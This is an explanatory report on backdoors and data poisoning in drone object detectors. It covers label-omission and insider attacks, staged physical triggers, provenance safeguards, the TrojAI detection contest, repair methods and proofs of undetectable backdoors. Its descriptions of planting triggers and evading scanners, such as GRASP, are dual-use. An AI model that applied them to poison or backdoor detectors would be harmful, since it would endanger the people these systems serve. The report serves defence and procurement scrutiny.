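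A dishonest labeller can poison a training set by leaving out labels, without editing any photographs. The T-shirt attack by Ma and colleagues left out the box around anyone in a blue shirt in about 3% of the training images. If the fictional company divides its 10,000 photographs evenly among 20 labellers, each handles 500, or 5%. That would be enough for an attack of that size, but only the photographs that show the shirt would be useful. The other 19 labellers would also keep drawing boxes around people in the same shirt, which would work against the attack. A labeller acting alone would probably need a cue that is common in their own batch and rare elsewhere.

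The company could have a second person label a random tenth of the photographs. If one labeller had left out the box in 100 photographs, the second person would disagree about ten of them on average. Ten missing boxes might look like carelessness, unless someone noticed that the people in all ten photographs wore the same shirt. It is uncertain how practical such an attack would be. According to the 250-document study, fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, but this route's feasibility has been studied less than that of poisoning the web.

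An employee with access to the stored data has more options. They could change labels after the review, or tamper with the test photographs so that the damage doesn't show. With access to the training program, they could add the BadDet+ penalty. The hashes that Carlini and colleagues proposed would not stop them, because that defence relies on an honest maintainer, and an insider who can replace a photograph may also be able to replace its hash. The NSA and its partners recommend that each person sign their changes, and that organisations keep an append-only record, which people can add to but not delete from. No single person could then alter the data without leaving a trace.

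### Scenes staged for the camera

An attacker can also change what the drone films without touching any files. For example, someone could paint orange squares on the roofs of several trucks in the city where the company takes its photographs. The camera would record the squares, and an honest labeller would write "truck". This is the simplest clean-label attack, and it rarely worked when Zeng and colleagues tried it.

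Staging might work better for hiding objects. An attacker could try to imitate Align, the clean-label attack that Dunnett and colleagues tested, by leaving markers on empty ground along the drone's usual route, where a labeller would correctly draw no box. But the researchers pasted their triggers in digitally, so physical markers may not work as well. Staging is more dangerous if a labeller helps, because the T-shirt attack needed only real footage of the shirt and missing boxes.

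The May 2025 guidance does not discuss staged scenes, and file checks would not reveal one because the photograph is authentic, its hash matches, and the record of its origin is accurate. A company would have a better chance of detecting one if it photographed many places on different dates and looked for unusual objects that appear in only one place.

### Updates learned in the field

Retraining on new footage gives an attacker another chance to tamper with the training data. The NSA and its partners advise organisations to verify the model again whenever they add new data or user feedback, and to protect that material as carefully as the original training data. A pilot who corrects a wrong bounding box in flight is also labelling data. If an organisation uses the current detector to label new images to save time, any backdoor in that detector can pass into the next version along with its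 ordinary mistakes.

A predictable schedule also helps an attacker. Carlini and colleagues studied Wikipedia, which publishes a copy of all its articles twice a month and copies them in a known order. Someone who edits an article shortly before it is copied gets the edit into the published copy, even if a volunteer soon reverts it. The researchers estimated that an attacker could get edits into 6.5% of English articles this way. A drone programme that films the same streets on the first Monday of every month and retrains on the footage has a similar weakness.

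Under the guidance's rule of thumb, abrupt change suggests poisoning, while gradual change suggests drift, the natural decline in a model's accuracy as the world changes. This may work for crude sabotage, but with a backdoor the operator would probably see neither pattern until the trigger appeared.

### How many people handle Ukraine's drone footage

The route from camera to model can be long, as with footage from the war in Ukraine. On March 12, 2026, the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that Ukrainian companies and allied countries could train AI models on millions of drone videos and other battlefield data. Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026) report in *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* that partners may train on the videos but not take them away, and that a dedicated centre in the defence ministry controls access.

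Ukrainian crews have more than 9,000 drones in the air, which record many terabytes of footage a day, according to Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* (2026). The footage is often scattered across different units and databases. Some of it passes through intermediaries such as OCHI, a non-profit system that collects video from more than 15,000 crews, as ThePrint reported. Operators with combat experience annotate the data that the ministry offers. Developers, drone makers and military insiders told Euromaidan Press that battlefield data is often very inconsistent in quality, which would make a few deliberate errors harder to notice.

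Avengers Labs, the training platform of Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, has 5 million annotated frames, according to the ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. More than 100 Ukrainian companies use a second platform, Brave1 Dataroom, according to the ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. The US software company Palantir helped to develop Brave1 Dataroom, according to Resilience Media. The UK signed an agreement for access to Avengers Labs on August 24, 2026. Three days later, a defence source confirmed that the UK was considering using the data for decision support and target identification, according to Rozouvan's *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (2026).

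A single frame might pass from a drone crew to its unit, then to a database operator, an annotator, the ministry's centre and a company that trains a detector, before a foreign army flies drones that use the detector. Russian forces also know that drones are filming them, so they could stage scenes without access to any of these systems. The last organisation in the chain therefore has to rely on people it will never meet, although none of this is evidence that anyone has tampered with the footage.

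The published accounts don't make clear exactly what partners receive. Ritters (2026), in *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab*, reports that a portal gives allies "direct access" to more than two million hours of footage. But the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, in *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield*, describes training without direct access to sensitive databases. OCHI's founder also gave a total of two million hours for his own system in December 2024, and it is unclear whether the two collections overlap.

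The terms seem designed mainly to keep the data secret and preserve Ukraine's bargaining power. A drone developer for Ukraine's National Guard, who goes by "Walrus", told Euromaidan Press that security was the primary concern because the images could reveal areas of operation and tactics. The ban on taking videos away could make tampering harder to investigate. If a British detector started to miss a certain vehicle, its developers would need to re-examine the exact frames it was trained on. They would have no copy, so they would depend on the Ukrainian centre having kept that version. A single centre is well placed to keep such records, but an insider there could also affect many companies' models at once.

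### What each safeguard proves

The guidance of May 2025 recommends several safeguards for data that passes through many hands. Each of them proves something fairly narrow.

| Safeguard | What a successful check shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic hash | The file is the same as when somebody hashed it | Whether it was already altered by then |
| Digital signature | The holder of a certain key approved exactly this file | Whether that person was honest, and whether anyone stole the key |
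| Provenance record | Who recorded which change, and in what order | What happened before the first entry, and whether the entries are true |
| Supplier's certificate | The supplier declares that it knows of no compromised data | Whether the supplier looked |

Suppose the fictional company receives its 10,000 photographs on Monday, with 100 of them already altered, and hashes them all that afternoon. If every hash still matches on Friday, the company can conclude that nobody changed a photograph during the week, but repeating the check will never reveal the 100 that were altered before they arrived. If the photographer had hashed the files in the camera, the company could also detect changes made on the way, but not a staged scene.

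A hash check also won't catch someone who can replace both a photograph and its entry in the list of hashes. The agencies therefore want the original data signed, and each later version signed by whoever changed it. Signing requires a private key that only the signer should have, so an intruder without the key can't produce a valid signature. When the company crops or resizes a photograph permanently, it should store the result as a new entry and document the change. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, the agencies advise stopping the run and auditing everything.

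The guidance also recommends content credentials, which attach a cryptographically protected history to a media file. It quotes a caution that this history provides context but does not by itself establish whether the content is true. The whole provenance record has the same limit, and is probably most useful after someone has found a problem. If the company discovers one ambulance labelled "truck" and can trace it to a particular labeller on a particular day, it can check the rest of that person's work, remove the bad photographs and retrain, without having to search all 10,000 photographs.

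Supplier certificates are weaker evidence, because a supplier that has never inspected its data can honestly declare that it knows of nothing wrong. The agencies partly recognise this by asking model providers, ideally, to describe their filtering methods and supply test results. They also concede that prescribing precise methods for filtering the data behind large pretrained models is currently impractical.

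They suggest adding clean training data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples when there are few of them, but this advice now looks doubtful. The language-model study, published five months later, found that more clean data made little difference. The advice may still hold for detectors, but a company shouldn't rely on it until someone has tested it on images.

All of this guidance is voluntary. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) "encouraged" defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it. The US defence department covered controls on its own suppliers in a separate guide two months later.

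### Whether anyone has done it

Carlini and colleagues looked for real split-view poisoning by searching for domains whose owner and images had both changed. They found one among the larger domains in CC3M. It belonged to a speculator who returned an advertisement in place of every image. They found none among the few thousand domains they examined in LAION-400M. Neither NIST's list of real poisoning cases nor the May 2025 guidance includes a case involving a camera system, so none of these sources documents a publicly confirmed poisoning of a deployed drone's vision system.

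That is weaker reassurance than it may seem, since a drone that overlooks a truck because of a backdoor appears to have made an ordinary mistake, and an army that found a poisoned model would have good reasons to keep quiet. But the experiments also suggest reasons for an attacker to prefer other methods. Poisoning a detector often requires tampering with a large share of the training images, and the trigger may fail at the wrong distance or angle. Jamming a drone's radio link, by contrast, doesn't require access to training data.

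Military interest in data poisoning is public. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) argues that the United States should covertly poison the training data of its adversaries' AI systems, but gives no evidence that any country has done so. Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, discusses data corruption as a military strategy. A legal analysis, the Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026*, finds no solid historical precedent for data poisoning in international law. Traditional sabotage is easier to classify because it usually does its damage soon after the act, whereas a poisoned image may do nothing for years, and by then it may be hard to establish who put it in the dataset.

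## Testing a finished model for a hidden trigger: the TrojAI programme

Hashes, signatures and image scans do not help a buyer who receives a finished detector without its training photographs. Suppose the fictional company is such a buyer. It has a model file containing millions of parameters, and the detector reaches the promised F1 score of 0.918 on the company's own test photographs. The company wants to know whether some marking on a roof would make the detector label an ambulance as a truck.

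Trying markings at random won't work. Even a patch of ten by ten pixels, with eight possible colours per pixel, allows $8^{100}$ patterns, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, so a practical test has to use the model's parameters.

From 2020, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme called TrojAI to develop such tests. "Trojan" is the programme's word for a backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), assumes a buyer who, much like the fictional company, outsources a model's development and has to check what arrives.

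### How the programme tested the tests

Over the life of TrojAI, its evaluation team, led by NIST, built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from tiny malware detectors to language models with 9 billion parameters, and 918 were object detectors. In each round of the contest, NIST released some models with the answers and kept others secret. Research teams submitted programs that had to return the probability that a given model had a backdoor, and NIST ran them on computers without internet access. According to IARPA, a public leaderboard showed the results.

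The programme eventually made AUROC its main score, in this case for how well a program ranks backdoored models above clean ones.

Many of the backdoors worked only when the trigger was on one class of object, in one colour or in one part of the picture. NIST created these backdoors by also putting the trigger on other objects during training and leaving their labels correct. If the fictional company's detector had a backdoor of this kind, an inspector could put the orange square on a bus and see nothing unusual. In one of NIST's example images, the trigger is in the middle of a roundabout, where it could be mistaken for public art. According to IARPA's summary of the programme (2024), a trigger can also be something that already exists in the world but is present only when the attacker wants it to be.

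TrojAI's teams settled on two main approaches. One searches for the trigger, and the other looks for traces of it in the model's weights, the parameters that multiply the signals inside a network. Reese and colleagues call searching for the trigger "arguably the most successful approach", especially as the models grew.

### Searching for a small change that flips many predictions

A backdoor gives a model a shortcut to one of its classes. In the small scoring model used earlier, an orange square adds 5 to an ambulance's score, raising it from −2 to 3. Without the backdoor, someone would need a much larger alteration, changing the vehicle's apparent shape, to get the same result. The search therefore looks for a class that the model assigns after a suspiciously small change.

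Neural Cleanse, an early method that both TrojAI teams and their critics use as a reference point, does this for classifiers. The inspector needs a few clean photographs and begins by choosing a possible target class $t$, such as "truck". A program then looks for a patch that solves

$$\min_{m,\,p}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f((1-m)\,x_i + m\,p),\; t\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

Here $x_i$ is one of $n$ clean photographs, $p$ holds the colours of the patch, and $m$ is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The patch replaces the photograph where $m$ is 1 and leaves it unchanged where $m$ is 0. The first term is small when the model classifies most of the altered photographs as "truck". The second grows with the area of the patch, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to that area.

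The program starts with a random patch. It uses the model's parameters to calculate how a slight change to each pixel would affect the total, adjusts all the pixels to improve the total, and repeats the process. This is the same procedure as training, except that the parameters stay fixed and the picture changes. The inspector runs the search once for each class and compares the sizes of the patches. If it takes about 900 pixels to make the model classify other vehicles as cars, 1,000 for buses and 40 for trucks, the model probably has a backdoor that makes it answer "truck".

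The search takes far longer for object detectors. With the 80 classes of COCO, there are 6,320 ways to turn one class into another, and a detector scores many candidate boxes for each object. In the 2022 detector round, TrojAI allowed ten minutes per model, while existing scanners would have needed 50 hours on average. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts developed a faster scanner, ODSCAN. It first uses a few clean images to pick the most likely pairs of classes. It then places a polygon patch near objects of the first class and adjusts it for a few steps to see which boxes' predictions begin to shift towards the second class. It continues with only the most responsive boxes. Finally, it checks how often the finished patch succeeds and how confident the detector is in the wrong class.

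ODSCAN took a few hundred seconds to scan each model. On 594 object detectors from the two rounds, 290 of which had backdoors, its average detection accuracy was 0.94, compared with 0.61 for scanners adapted from image classification.

The evaluation team's own experiments suggest that such searches often find the real backdoor. The team optimised small patches on traffic signs for a set of classifiers and examined those that fooled a backdoored model more than 80% of the time. Where the original class of sign had a planted trigger, 73% of the patches led to the same wrong answer as that trigger, and most looked similar to it.

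The method assumes that the trigger is small and consistent. ODSCAN looks only for polygons, on the grounds that other kinds of trigger are hard to use on physical objects. That is reasonable for a sticker on a roof, but ODSCAN might not find the cartoon bear on the T-shirt that hid people from YOLOv3, because that print is large and changes shape as the wearer moves. An attacker can also prepare for the search. One of TrojAI's teams developed GRASP, an attack that makes the model's response to the trigger harder for a search to find through small adjustments, without weakening the backdoor.

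### Training a classifier on model weights

The alternative is faster and doesn't require running the model. It looks for the changes that training in a backdoor makes to the parameters. In many classifiers, for instance, a trigger that works on every class leaves unusually large positive weights in the last layer, in the row for the target class, because the model has to assign pictures of every other class to that one when the trigger is present. If the weights in the rows for "car", "bus" and "ambulance" add up to 6, 7 and 7, and those for "truck" add up to 14, an inspector has reason to look further.

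Most backdoors don't show up so plainly, so researchers train a second model to recognise the traces they leave. Hossain and Oates (2022), in *Backdoor Attack Detection in Computer Vision by Applying Matrix Factorization*, trained theirs on 144 object detectors from the 2022 TrojAI round and tested it on another 144. The detectors were of two types, all trained on COCO. The method has four steps.

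1. Take the weights of the last 30 layers of each detector. Layers differ in size, so a random projection, which multiplies the weights by a table of random numbers, turns each layer into a list of 2,000 numbers.
2. Reduce the 30 lists to ten that preserve 90% of the variation between them.
3. Separate these ten lists into underlying patterns with independent vector analysis, a technique that researchers also use on brain scans. For detector number $k$ it assumes that $X^{[k]} = A^{[k]}S^{[k]}$, where $X^{[k]}$ is the ten lists, $S^{[k]}$ the patterns and $A^{[k]}$ the proportions in which they are mixed. The technique uses the statistical links between detectors to estimate the patterns.
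4. Give the patterns and the known answers for the 144 training detectors to a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. It then rates the other 144.

The AUROC was 0.89. The only comparable method they found, Detector Cleanse, reached 0.81 and took more than ten times as long. Hossain and Oates give margins of error of 0.09 and 0.12, so the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. (Their formula gives a margin of only about 0.05 for 144 detectors, which suggests either an error or a smaller test.)

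Results from the next object-detector round are a better guide to how far one can trust the weights. In 2023, NIST used three types of object detector and more varied data, including aerial photographs from the DOTA dataset. The table compares AUROC scores from the two rounds.

| Method | 2022 round | 2023 round |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the trigger (Purdue) | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Simple linear classifier on the weights | 0.96 | 0.52 |
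| Statistics of the weights | – | 0.75 |
| Weight factorisation (Hossain and Oates) | 0.89 | – |
| Patterns in the detector's misclassifications | – | 0.76 |

The linear classifier matched the best search method in 2022 but did no better than chance a year later. Reese and colleagues explain that the first round, with two types of detector and one dataset, favoured methods that learn from other models. The factorisation study's score of 0.89 comes from that easier round and is no reason to expect the same on a mixed collection of drone vision models.

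Weight analysis also tends to get worse as models grow, because a backdoor in a large network can be spread over many tiny changes. The greatest obstacle for a buyer, though, is the need for reference models. The fictional company has one detector, and to use this method it would have to train dozens of similar ones, half of them with backdoors that resemble the one it fears. If the classifier then returned a probability of 0.8, the company would still have no trigger to show the supplier, whereas a search produces a patch that anyone can print and test.

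### False alarms on clean models

Clean models have weaknesses of their own, and some of these look like backdoors. The evaluation team counted the clean models that at least half of the research teams misjudged with their best program. In most rounds, these were between 4% and 14% of the clean models. In the 2022 detector round, they were 8 out of 72.

Developers had trained some of the misjudged models more heavily than the others on deliberately disturbed images, which is a standard defence against evasion. The pattern did not appear in every round, but it means that a supplier who defends a model against evasion may deliver one that fails a test for hidden triggers.

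How often a patch works can help to show whether it is a planted trigger. In the experiment with traffic signs, small patches optimised against models without a matching planted trigger succeeded at most 80% of the time, whereas NIST had built its triggers to work almost always. The gap is narrower for object detectors. ODSCAN's reconstruction of a real trigger is often imperfect and works only 50% to 70% of the time, while some patches work more than 50% of the time on clean detectors.

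A natural weakness can still be dangerous, because an opponent who discovers it can use it without having tampered with anything. The evaluation team trained a classifier on Functional Map of the World, which contains more than a million satellite images, and found that its error rate on military facilities was significantly different for pictures taken between eight and nine in the morning. The team had tried many time windows and reported the most extreme, so the effect is probably smaller than it looks.

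False alarms matter more in procurement than in a contest, because about half of TrojAI's models had backdoors and the share among commercial drone detectors is presumably far lower. Suppose that 10 in 1,000 have one, and that a test finds 90% of backdoors and wrongly flags 10% of clean models. It would flag 9 backdoored models and 99 clean ones, so a flagged model would have a 92% chance of being clean. A buyer should therefore respond to a flagged model by questioning the supplier and testing the reconstructed patch with a real camera, rather than reject it outright.

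A clean result may be less trustworthy for backdoors that work only some of the time, because NIST mostly tested ones that worked nearly every time. When it tested 12 language models with less reliable backdoors, four programs that had previously made no ranking errors did worse, and the worst result was close to guessing. In another round on question answering, weaker backdoors made little difference. Nobody reported the same experiment for object detectors, where a backdoor that works only at some distances could still be useful to an attacker.

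### Removing a backdoor by further training

A buyer who can't be sure whether a model has a hidden trigger might still try to remove one. The simplest method is to continue training the model on trusted images. When Truong and colleagues did this in 2020 with classifiers they had poisoned, it removed most of the effect without reducing accuracy. The trusted images made up 19% of each dataset, and the tampered part made up 76%. However, one of the three architectures, NasNet, still gave the attacker's answer almost 20% of the time when a black square was present.

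It is not obvious why this should work at all. In the small scoring model, clean photographs never pull the weight $w$ on the orange square back towards zero. Training changes $w$ according to the slope of the loss, which is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w} = -\frac{y\,Q}{1+e^{m}}$$

where $y$ is 1 for a truck and −1 for an ambulance, and $m$ is again the score in favour of the correct label. Without a square, $Q$ is 0 and so is the slope.

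Real networks differ because the backdoor shares parameters with the ordinary task, so adjusting those parameters for clean images can also disrupt the backdoor. The amount of disruption depends on the model, how long the training lasts and how the attacker planted the backdoor, which may be why NasNet kept more of the backdoor than the other two.

Retraining on clean images has worked less well on object detectors. The BadDet backdoor that makes a detector report nonexistent objects survived almost intact, and BadDet+ often survived too in the 2026 tests. The BadDet+ attacker controls the training program, so a buyer faces a more deliberate backdoor than those Truong and colleagues planted by changing images and labels. The favourable 2020 result therefore doesn't apply to a detector from an untrusted supplier.

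Retraining is more promising once a search has found the trigger. The company can put the orange square on ambulances and label them "ambulance". Now $Q$ is 1, and the slope at $w = 5$ is 0.95, so training pushes $w$ down. Once $w$ falls below 2, the model gives an ambulance with a square a negative score and classifies it correctly. FeatureRE, a TrojAI method for classifiers that combines search and repair, reduced attack success to 0.26%. Such a repair removes only the backdoor that the search found, and some of TrojAI's models had up to four triggers.

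For its last rounds, TrojAI introduced a score called fidelity to compare repairs:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

ASR is the attack success rate. If a repair cut the success of the orange square from 92% to 23% and lowered the detector's F1 from 0.918 to 0.872, the fidelity would be 0.75 × 0.95, or 0.71. (F1 stands in for accuracy here.)

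In the image classification round, a method that removed suspicious weights scored 0.52. The best method scored either 0.94 or 0.97; Reese and colleagues give both figures. It leaves the model in place and corrects its internal signals for each new picture, after comparing them with those for 300 reference images. Training this method required 288 other classifiers, half of them with backdoors. TrojAI held no repair round for object detectors.

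The fictional company also couldn't calculate its fidelity score, because it can't measure attack success without the trigger. It would know how much accuracy the model had lost in the repair, but not how much the repair had reduced attack success. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem and say that defenders can't be certain a repaired model is clean.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

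Better programs might overcome some of these limits. However, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that a malicious trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test will detect, provided that certain cryptographic problems are as hard as most experts believe.

The first construction works with any classifier and uses a digital signature, like the data records discussed earlier. The attacker adds a component that checks whether faint details of the input contain a valid signature. If they do, the model gives the attacker's chosen answer, and otherwise it behaves normally. Someone who can only feed pictures to the model and see its answers would have to forge a signature to find a picture that triggers the backdoor. An inspector who can open the model file might be able to see the added component.

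The second construction stays hidden even from an inspector who has all the parameters and the training data. It applies to a much narrower class of models, whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker draws those numbers from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret pattern. To tell the two distributions apart, the inspector would have to solve a problem related to the mathematics of lattices, on which many newer encryption systems rely. A similar result for simple networks with one hidden layer relies on the difficulty of finding a faint, sparse pattern in noisy data.

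If its assumptions hold, the proof for inspectors who can read the parameters rules out a general scanner that could guarantee to find every backdoor in every model. But it does not cover a YOLO detector trained in the usual way, and none of this work shows that BadNets or BadDet+ is undetectable. The result also assumes that the attacker trains the model, so it does not cover an attacker who can only slip altered photographs into a dataset. The trigger is a precise, faint change to the input, which is easy to make in an image file but hard to deliver through a drone's camera.

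The assumptions remain unproven, and some are safer than others. Proving that secure digital signatures exist would settle P versus NP, a major open question in computer science. The first construction needs only one secure signature scheme to exist, so it would fail only if every such scheme could be broken. The other two depend on particular problems being hard to solve, and a fast algorithm for one of those problems would defeat the corresponding backdoor without breaking the rest of cryptography. In January 2026, Reese and colleagues still listed cryptographically secure backdoors among the threats that need new defences.

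Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan replied to the 2022 result in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), which shows that one can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. Suppose that the correct answer is a linear function $g$ of the input, and that a model $f$ matches it on almost all inputs but has a backdoor somewhere. To get the answer for a suspicious input $x$, the user picks a random $r$ and calculates

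$$f(x + r) - f(r)$$

For a linear function this equals $g(x)$. But the model only receives $x + r$ and $r$, which both look random, so neither is likely to contain the trigger. Repeating this with several values of $r$ and combining the results makes an error very unlikely.

The guarantee depends on the correct answers following a certain kind of mathematical rule, and the paper gives methods for linear functions, polynomials and one other well-behaved family. No such rule is known for whether a photograph shows an ambulance. For example, adding two aerial photographs together doesn't produce a picture whose correct label is the sum of theirs. For drones, the paper so far gives a reason to keep looking for repairs that don't depend on detecting a backdoor, but it doesn't provide a usable one.

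### From the laboratory to the field

TrojAI tested model files on a server, so its results do not show how a poisoned detector would behave on a moving aircraft. DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, aims to address that gap with a programme called SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness). The programme aims to build an AI red team, a group that plays the attacker, to assess military systems under operational conditions. The attacks it considers include data poisoning and physical patches. Reese and colleagues also recommend that organisations set up a red team or a certification body to test models before using them in critical systems.

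Like any other inspector, a red team that flew a suspect drone over a row of vehicles would see the backdoor only if one of them carried the right marking. It could learn more by planting a backdoor itself. The team could give a unit a detector with a known trigger, see whether the acceptance checks detect the backdoor, and then measure the heights and angles from which a marking on a real roof still triggers it.

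## How this risk differs from ordinary software risk: NIST's study of public-safety drones

Few police or fire services have a red team, and most buy a drone as a finished product. Sheh, Geappen and Harriss (2024) wrote *Autonomous Cybersecurity and AI Risk Management for Uncrewed Systems* for buyers like these. Sheh and Harriss work on drones at NIST, and Geappen is an independent researcher. One of their main examples is the "drone as first responder", which waits in a weatherproof rooftop pod. When an emergency call comes in, it takes off by itself, flies the mission with little human help and returns to its pod to charge. It often has a live connection to the software that dispatches crews.

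The paper covers security and AI risks in general. It describes an evasion attack, in which stickers make a vision model misread a road sign, but mentions poisoning only briefly, in a reference to accidental poisoning of a shared data source. Its questions still apply well to deliberate poisoning.

### Where is the AI, and who knows?

Sheh and colleagues advise buyers to look for AI at every level of a drone's behaviour, from motor control to decisions about the mission. Some of these functions may run on ordinary code. A route planner, for example, could follow hand-written rules or be a cloud service that has learned from the organisation's past flights. The object detector has almost certainly learned from labelled photographs. Only the learned parts have training data that someone could have altered, so a buyer needs to identify them before asking about poisoning.

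Software supply chains are so complicated, according to Sheh and colleagues, that even the vendor who deals with the customer may not fully know what AI a product contains. Buyers can be just as uninformed. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024) draws on interviews with five organisations in insurance, banking and the media. Some didn't know that they were using AI, and the others knew about the risks but had nobody who could assess them. The sample is very small and includes no police or fire services.

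Updates can also change the answer without anyone noticing. Sheh and colleagues describe a drone that automatically compensates for wind. The pilot flies it as if the air were still, and may not realise how windy it is until the drone reaches its limits. A new detector can go unnoticed in the same way because the screen still shows the same boxes. The police service treats the update as routine, although different people may have labelled the training photographs.

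At a workshop in February 2024, an audience of mostly public-safety users voted for the ten most important questions to ask about such systems. None of the ten covers who supplied or labelled the training images. One covers where maps, positioning and other input data come from and how the system authenticates them, and another covers who can modify stored data. A buyer could extend both to training data by asking who took the photographs, who labelled them, which pretrained model the developer started from, and who can change any of these now. The vendor may have to pass the questions on to its own suppliers. If nobody can answer one of them, the buyer still learns which part of the product has gone unchecked.

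### Tracing a bad decision

Sheh and colleagues distinguish transparent AI, whose decisions people can trace, from opaque AI. They compare two machines that catch a ball. One calculates the ball's path from the laws of physics, so an engineer can prepare it for the Moon by changing the number for gravity. The other learned from many throws and has no such number, so it has to be retrained, and nobody can tell afterwards whether some of its behaviour still depends on the Earth's gravity. A detector with a backdoor presents the same difficulty because it has no entry for "orange square" that an engineer could delete.

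Sheh and colleagues also warn about software meant to explain a model's decisions. Suppose the fictional company's detector labelled an ambulance as a truck in ten frames, all showing a white ambulance with an orange square on its roof, filmed around noon. The square would explain all ten errors, but so would glare from the white roof. Widely used tools such as LIME and SHAP estimate which parts of an input affected the answer. They might highlight the roof, which fits both explanations. In their terms, Sheh and colleagues would call this "an" explanation, one of many that fit the observed behaviour, instead of "the" explanation. An investigator would learn more by filming an ambulance with a square at dusk and one without a square at noon.

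Finding the cause matters because an operator needs to know where else the same failure could happen. Sheh and colleagues say that opaque systems can be difficult or impossible to trace, which is a little too pessimistic for poisoning. If the company suspects a particular batch of 100 photographs, it can train several detectors with the batch and several without it. If the square works only on detectors trained with the batch, the company has found the cause. An accidental weakness seldom has such an obvious possible cause to test. But the experiment requires the original photographs, the computing power to retrain the detectors and a good guess about the batch. A police service will usually have none of these and would depend on its supplier.

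Often nobody will investigate the tampering. Sheh and colleagues point out that people who work with unpredictable systems get used to odd behaviour, and that an attacker inside the organisation can blame suspicious events "on the AI". In one of their examples, a surveillance drone consistently misses unusual events in one sector. Staff could easily attribute this to poor training even if someone had planned the failure.

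### One model in every drone

Sheh and colleagues argue that when a whole fleet of drones runs the same model, it effectively has a single driver. If a human driver crashes too often, they lose their licence and everybody else keeps driving. The equivalent penalty for the fleet would be to ground every drone, which they say is not a viable way to control the risk.

Bugs in ordinary software can also affect a whole fleet, since 20 drones with the same program share all its bugs. But an operator who understands a bug can often work around it. If a fault in the code affects only flights below 20 metres, the fleet can stay above 20 metres until the fault is fixed. An operator who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know the trigger doesn't know which conditions to avoid. The operator could keep the drones flying by turning off the detection model and having people watch the video, provided that the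 drones can fly without the model and the service has enough staff.

Sending a second drone to check would not help much if it ran the same poisoned model. Suppose a detector misses 10% of ordinary ambulances. If two drones made their errors independently, both would miss the same ambulance only 1% of the time. But if the poisoned model misses 92% of ambulances marked with an orange square, both drones would miss a marked ambulance about 85% of the time, even if their errors were otherwise independent. Because they run the same model, their errors are likely to coincide more often than that. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers who duplicate a function for reliability to check that the two versions' errors are uncorrelated. But two different detectors trained on the same poisoned photographs could pass this check if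 none of the test pictures contained the trigger.

One of the ten workshop questions asks how the operator would return to a good model after a failure. In a poisoning case, a good model is one that the company trained before the altered images arrived. If they arrived in March and somebody discovers them in September, every version trained since March is suspect. The company needs the February version, a record of the data used to train each version, and equipment that can still run the old model. Sheh and colleagues note that a learned model may not work on a replacement system.

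### A coding fault and a poisoned model

Two different faults could make the company's detector label the same ambulance as a truck. In the first, because of a programmer's mistake, the code that handles the detector's results renames every vehicle longer than 60 pixels "truck", including the 64-pixel ambulance from the earlier example. In the second, the code is correct, but the 100 altered photographs have taught the model to associate an orange square with trucks.

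| | Coding fault | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Where the fault lies | In one line of code | In the model's parameters, because of 100 training photographs |
| Whether review can see it | A programmer can read the line | Code review can't; a review of the photographs might |
| Whether someone can reproduce it | Yes, with any vehicle longer than 60 pixels | Yes, but only with the trigger, at a suitable size and angle |
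| What a fix is | Correct the line | Remove the photographs and retrain, or train the model to ignore the known trigger |
| How one knows the fix worked | Test vehicles just below and above 60 pixels, and confirm that no other line changed | Measure the attack success rate for the known trigger and repeat all other tests |

This comparison makes ordinary software look easier to check than it is. Reviewers overlook faults in large programs for years, and testing can't prove that none remain. But a reviewer who reads a faulty line of code can work out which vehicles it affects, which nobody can do by reading a model's millions of parameters.

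NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations published in 2023, includes several of these differences. An appendix lists risks that are new or greater in AI than in traditional software. One is that intentional or unintentional changes during training may fundamentally alter how a system performs. This covers poisoning, although the item does not use the word. Other risks are the difficulty of deciding what to test and the inability to predict or detect side effects "beyond statistical measures".

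Statistical testing gives only limited evidence that a repair has worked. Suppose the company retrains its detector and tests it on 300 photographs of ambulances with orange squares, and the detector labels them all correctly. If the true failure rate were $p$, the chance of seeing no failures would be $(1-p)^{300}$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.01, so the company can be fairly confident that the square now works less than 1% of the time on similar photographs. The test does not show whether the detector also responds to a second trigger, such as a blue circle.

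The repair might also cause new errors. When a programmer corrects one line, comparing the two versions shows that the rest of the code is unchanged. Retraining can change every parameter, so the repaired detector might be worse at recognising buses. Sheh and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that overlooks certain objects on the road. Its developer can add pictures of those objects to the training data, but may be unable to tell what else the vehicle would miss or whether the "patch" has caused errors elsewhere. An average score may not reveal such errors, as the results for speed-limit signs in the BadNets experiment showed.

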